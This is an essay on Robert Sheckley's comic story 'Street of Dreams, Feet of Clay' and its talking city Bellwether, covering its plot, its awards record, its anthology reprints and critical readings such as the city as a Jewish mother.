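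Sixty people from Earth have come to study Reflex and none has gone home. Wormser decides to be the first, intending only to deliver his report. The city has no laws to forbid it, but a friend offers him the vice-chairmanship of a club, the council votes against his leaving by seven to one, and ninety-nine per cent of the city's twenty million people also vote against it. A soldier with a sub-machine gun is waiting beside his ship. Wormser walks up the ramp anyway, and the gun goes off without hurting him. The central computer later tells him that he is two degrees off course and that the bullets were blanks, meant to test whether he was serious.

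Reflex is what Bellwether would like to be, a city full of people who want to stay. It seldom has to nag, because it deals with most wishes before anyone voices them and makes people feel uncomfortable when they are idle. That gives it more control over Wormser than Bellwether has over Carmody, who can tell the city's complaints from his own. The blanks show that Reflex will let a determined man go, but it may not be risking much, since Wormser begins to miss the city almost as soon as he is in space.

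## How editors, critics and readers have taken the story

"Street of Dreams, Feet of Clay" was not among the winners of the 1968 Galaxy Awards, which *Galaxy* announced in its March 1969 issue. Seven anthologies reprinted the story between 1969 and 1982, and their editors presented it variously as one of the year's best, as Jewish fiction, as urban fiction and as classroom reading. Critics have written very little about it, mostly a phrase or two about Bellwether in accounts of the novel.

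### Prizes, and the best of 1968

Frederik Pohl, who edited both *Galaxy* and its sister magazine *If*, wanted ordinary readers to choose the prizewinners. *Galaxy* explained that he sent a list of each magazine's stories for the year to a random sample of its subscribers, then sent the ten favourites to a second random sample, drawn from people who took both magazines. Clifford Simak's novel *Goblin Reservation* won the $1,000 first prize, Larry Niven's *Slowboat Cargo* won $250, and Robert Silverberg, Piers Anthony and Burt Filer won $100 each. Three of the five winning works were serials, which had two or three issues to make an impression, and only Filer's was a short story. Sheckley's story didn't win a prize, and because the announcement didn't list the other finalists, it may or may not have been among them.

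The story also received no nomination for either of the field's two main prizes, the Hugo, voted on by members of the World Science Fiction Convention, and the Nebula, voted on by professional writers. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Robert Sheckley* lists Hugo nominations only for his work of the 1950s, and a single Nebula nomination, for "Shall We Have a Little Talk?" (1965). SFWA's *Robert Sheckley*, the writers' own record, lists the same Nebula nomination.

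Donald Wollheim and Terry Carr thought more highly of the story. Wollheim was an editor at the paperback publisher Ace, where the two had started an annual anthology in 1965. They placed the story first of nineteen in *World's Best Science Fiction: 1969*. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Wollheim/Carr : World's Best SF*, it was Sheckley's only story in the series' seven volumes, and the 1969 volume was the first that the Science Fiction Book Club also issued in hardcover. Its position doesn't mean they ranked it best, because editors like to open with something short and inviting, and this is a seventeen-page comedy about a talking city.

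Six of the book's nineteen stories came from *Galaxy*. Two of these, Sheckley's story and Brian Aldiss's "Total Environment", appeared in the February issue. In Aldiss's story, researchers seal a growing population inside a tower to study overcrowding. The book opens with Sheckley's deserted city and places Aldiss's overcrowded tower later.

Even a reader who likes the February 1968 issue of *Galaxy* can skip Sheckley's story. In *Galaxy, Feb '68*, MPorcius (2025) reviews three stories from the issue, promises to review three more and mentions having already read Robert Bloch's, but Sheckley's is not among them. The issue's cover went to another story, "The Planet Slummers", a joke about collectors of kitsch. In a comment on the same blog, Cory Panshin recalls that the magazine already had the cover picture, by Vaughn Bodé, and commissioned "The Planet Slummers" to go with it.

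### Textbooks, cities and Pohl's second choice

Four anthologies included Sheckley's story in 1973 and 1974, and two of them were textbooks. Author Wars lists the two textbooks, Thomas Sanders's *Speculations* (1973) and *Tomorrow, and Tomorrow, and Tomorrow...* (1974), whose four editors included Frank Herbert. Both are more than six hundred pages long. American colleges were adding science fiction courses at the time, and their teachers evidently liked Sheckley, since teachers of such courses voted him the Jupiter Award for "A Suppliant in Space." The story probably suited classrooms because it is short and mostly dialogue, and students can argue about whether Carmody has anything to complain about.

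*The City: 2000 A.D.* (1976) presents the story as urban fiction. Its editors, Ralph Clem, Martin Greenberg and Joseph Olander, subtitled the book *Urban Life Through Science Fiction*. New York had nearly gone bankrupt the year before, so a clean, solvent city with nobody in it may have seemed an odd reproach. But Bellwether isn't much use as a guide to real urban trouble, because it has no crime, landlords or traffic, and charitable foundations helped to pay for it.

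The urban setting draws attention to an easily missed part of the joke. When people complained about the silent model cities, the planners gave the next one a voice. They don't seem to have considered that people might dislike having things done to them at all. This part of the joke doesn't depend on Bellwether resembling a mother, and an urban planner could take it as a fair warning about consultation.

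Pohl reprinted the story in 1982 in *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, a selection of favourites from his forty years as an editor. That he chose it again after fourteen years, from the enormous number of stories he had bought, is probably the highest praise anyone has given it. BookBrainz lists a German translation as "Die perfekte Stadt" ("The Perfect City"), a title that keeps some of the irony but drops the reference to feet of clay.

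The magazine *Galaxy's Edge* reprinted the story in July 2014. The fuller of the two Author Wars lists of printings includes only one collection of Sheckley's own work, a 727-page Centipede Press volume that SF Encyclopedia dates to 2021. For most of its history, then, readers have found the story in anthologies edited by other people. Sheckley may have seen no need to collect it because the episode was already in his novel.

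### The city as a Jewish mother

Jack Dann's *Wandering Stars* (1974), the first collection of science fiction and fantasy on Jewish themes, has done more than any other anthology to shape how people read the story. Author Wars lists five English editions of it, more than of any other book containing the story. The latest is a 1998 paperback from Jewish Lights, a religious publisher.

Big Sky Library's *Anthology series* lists Sheckley's story as the eleventh of thirteen in Dann's book. Earlier stories feature a rabbi on Venus, a golem (the clay servant of Jewish legend), a dybbuk (a wandering spirit that possesses the living) and Bernard Malamud's talking Jewbird. Isaac Bashevis Singer comes next, and Harlan Ellison supplies a comic Yiddish glossary. In this company, even the offer of a quarter of an orange sounds Jewish. Readers of *Galaxy* in 1968 had no such preparation, as they met the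 city alongside Poul Anderson's space traders and Fritz Leiber's four-hundred-year-old millionaire.

Malcolm Kiniry makes the comparison outright in the *Dictionary of Literary Biography*. In a passage that *Sheckley, Robert 1928-* quotes, he describes one of the novel's alternative Earths as having "a city that behaves like a Jewish mother", but he doesn't elaborate. Kiniry also discusses a Sheckley novel from 1978, so he was writing at least four years after Dann's anthology. He could have picked up the idea there, or he could just as easily have thought of it himself. The other descriptions, Hlavaty's "smothering mother" and Hachette's motherly love, don't say that the mother is Jewish.

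The comic Jewish mother was a familiar figure when Sheckley was writing. Dan Greenburg's humorous manual *How to Be a Jewish Mother* had been a bestseller a few years earlier, in the mid-1960s. The character presses food on people who are full, worries aloud about their health and reminds them of her sacrifices. Bellwether does all of this, and even offers milk at bedtime.

The chapters offer much less evidence that this mother is Jewish. Carmody's tour includes a Portuguese synagogue, but it seems to be part of the general jumble, and the city's planners and donors are the American establishment. The city answers every refusal with another question, and a reader can hear a Jewish comic rhythm in this, but someone who had never heard of the stereotype would still recognise an exhausting host. "Mother" therefore fits the text well, while "Jewish" is a reasonable guess based mainly on the rhythm,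 Sheckley's background and, since 1974, the story's place alongside the others in Dann's book.

Sheckley's background gives the guess only limited support. In a 2004 autobiographical essay, included in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, he says that his father's parents were Polish Jews from Warsaw and that his grandfather was a rabbi who never had a congregation. Sheckley would have known the jokes about Jewish mothers. But he describes his own mother, Rachel, as a farm girl from Lake Placid who had taught in a one-room school in Saskatchewan. He also remembers his parents telling him to take only as much food as he could eat and to think of the starving Finnish children. They used guilt to keep him from taking too much food, while Bellwether uses it to make people eat more.

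One objection to the comparison is that the joke rests on an unkind stereotype of someone who looks after everybody else, and the reader is supposed to side with the man who can't stand it. The lunch scene mostly escapes this objection, because it would be just as funny with an over-keen head waiter. Sheckley also makes Carmody rude and gives the city most of the good arguments.

The scene with the sweet wrapper is harder to defend. Bellwether complains about cleaning up after people, as many women in 1968 could have complained about housework. The complaint is fair, but Sheckley treats it as a joke. Although he lets the city be right about the litter, Carmody escapes a few minutes later without having to answer.

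Calling the city a mother also takes attention away from the planners. Unlike a real mother, Bellwether was designed by a study group. Its makers decided that it should talk, and either gave it the compulsion to complete things or failed to notice that it had one. Kiniry's comparison quickly conveys what it is like to be Carmody, but a reader who stops there will miss most of the satire on experts.

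### Bellwether in criticism of the novel

Critics disagree about *Dimension of Miracles* as a whole. Kiniry thinks Sheckley's novels suffer from thin characters and from inventions that don't add up to a coherent world, but that this one suffers least because it is almost openly a string of episodes. He calls it essentially a series of short stories, a form Sheckley was more comfortable with. SF Encyclopedia is less favorable, calling the novel "uneasy" and its reality funny in places but arbitrary. Ted Gioia, reviewing the novel, finds Sheckley "a maddening author to read" and thinks he had the talent to reach a mainstream audience.

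Kiniry and SF Encyclopedia are closer on Sheckley's strengths than these verdicts suggest. SF Encyclopedia also prefers his short fiction, and complains that his passive heroes leave the novels with little drive, so that each becomes a guided tour of whatever he wants to mock. The Bellwether chapters don't really have this fault, though they do include a guided tour. Kiniry describes Carmody as less a protagonist than "a beholder of oddities", which is true of him in much of the book, but in Bellwether he has an opponent. He argues, sulks, gives in and loses his temper, and the episode moves because the city responds to each of his replies. That may be why it worked as a magazine story, and why so many editors could present it apart from the novel without harming it.

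On Hlavaty's reading, Carmody eventually reaches his own Earth, which is oppressive and full of "garbage, noise, and violence", and has Seethwright take him away from there too. If so, the novel isn't simply recommending the untidy freedom of New York over the care of a spotless city. Carmody flees Bellwether, where one dropped wrapper causes a quarrel, but he can't bear the litter on his own Earth either. This applies only to the novel, since readers of the magazine version had no later Earths to compare with Bellwether.

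Readers often compare the novel with Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a BBC radio series in 1978. The most obvious parallel is Maudsley, the contractor who built the Earth on the cheap, because Adams also has a firm of planet-builders that made the Earth. Bellwether also resembles Adams's doors that sigh with pleasure when they open, and his other appliances whose makers gave them unwanted personalities. Adams told Neil Gaiman, in an interview for Gaiman's book *Don't Panic*, that he read Sheckley only after the *Guide* was in print. He found some of the resemblances eerie but said they were coincidence.
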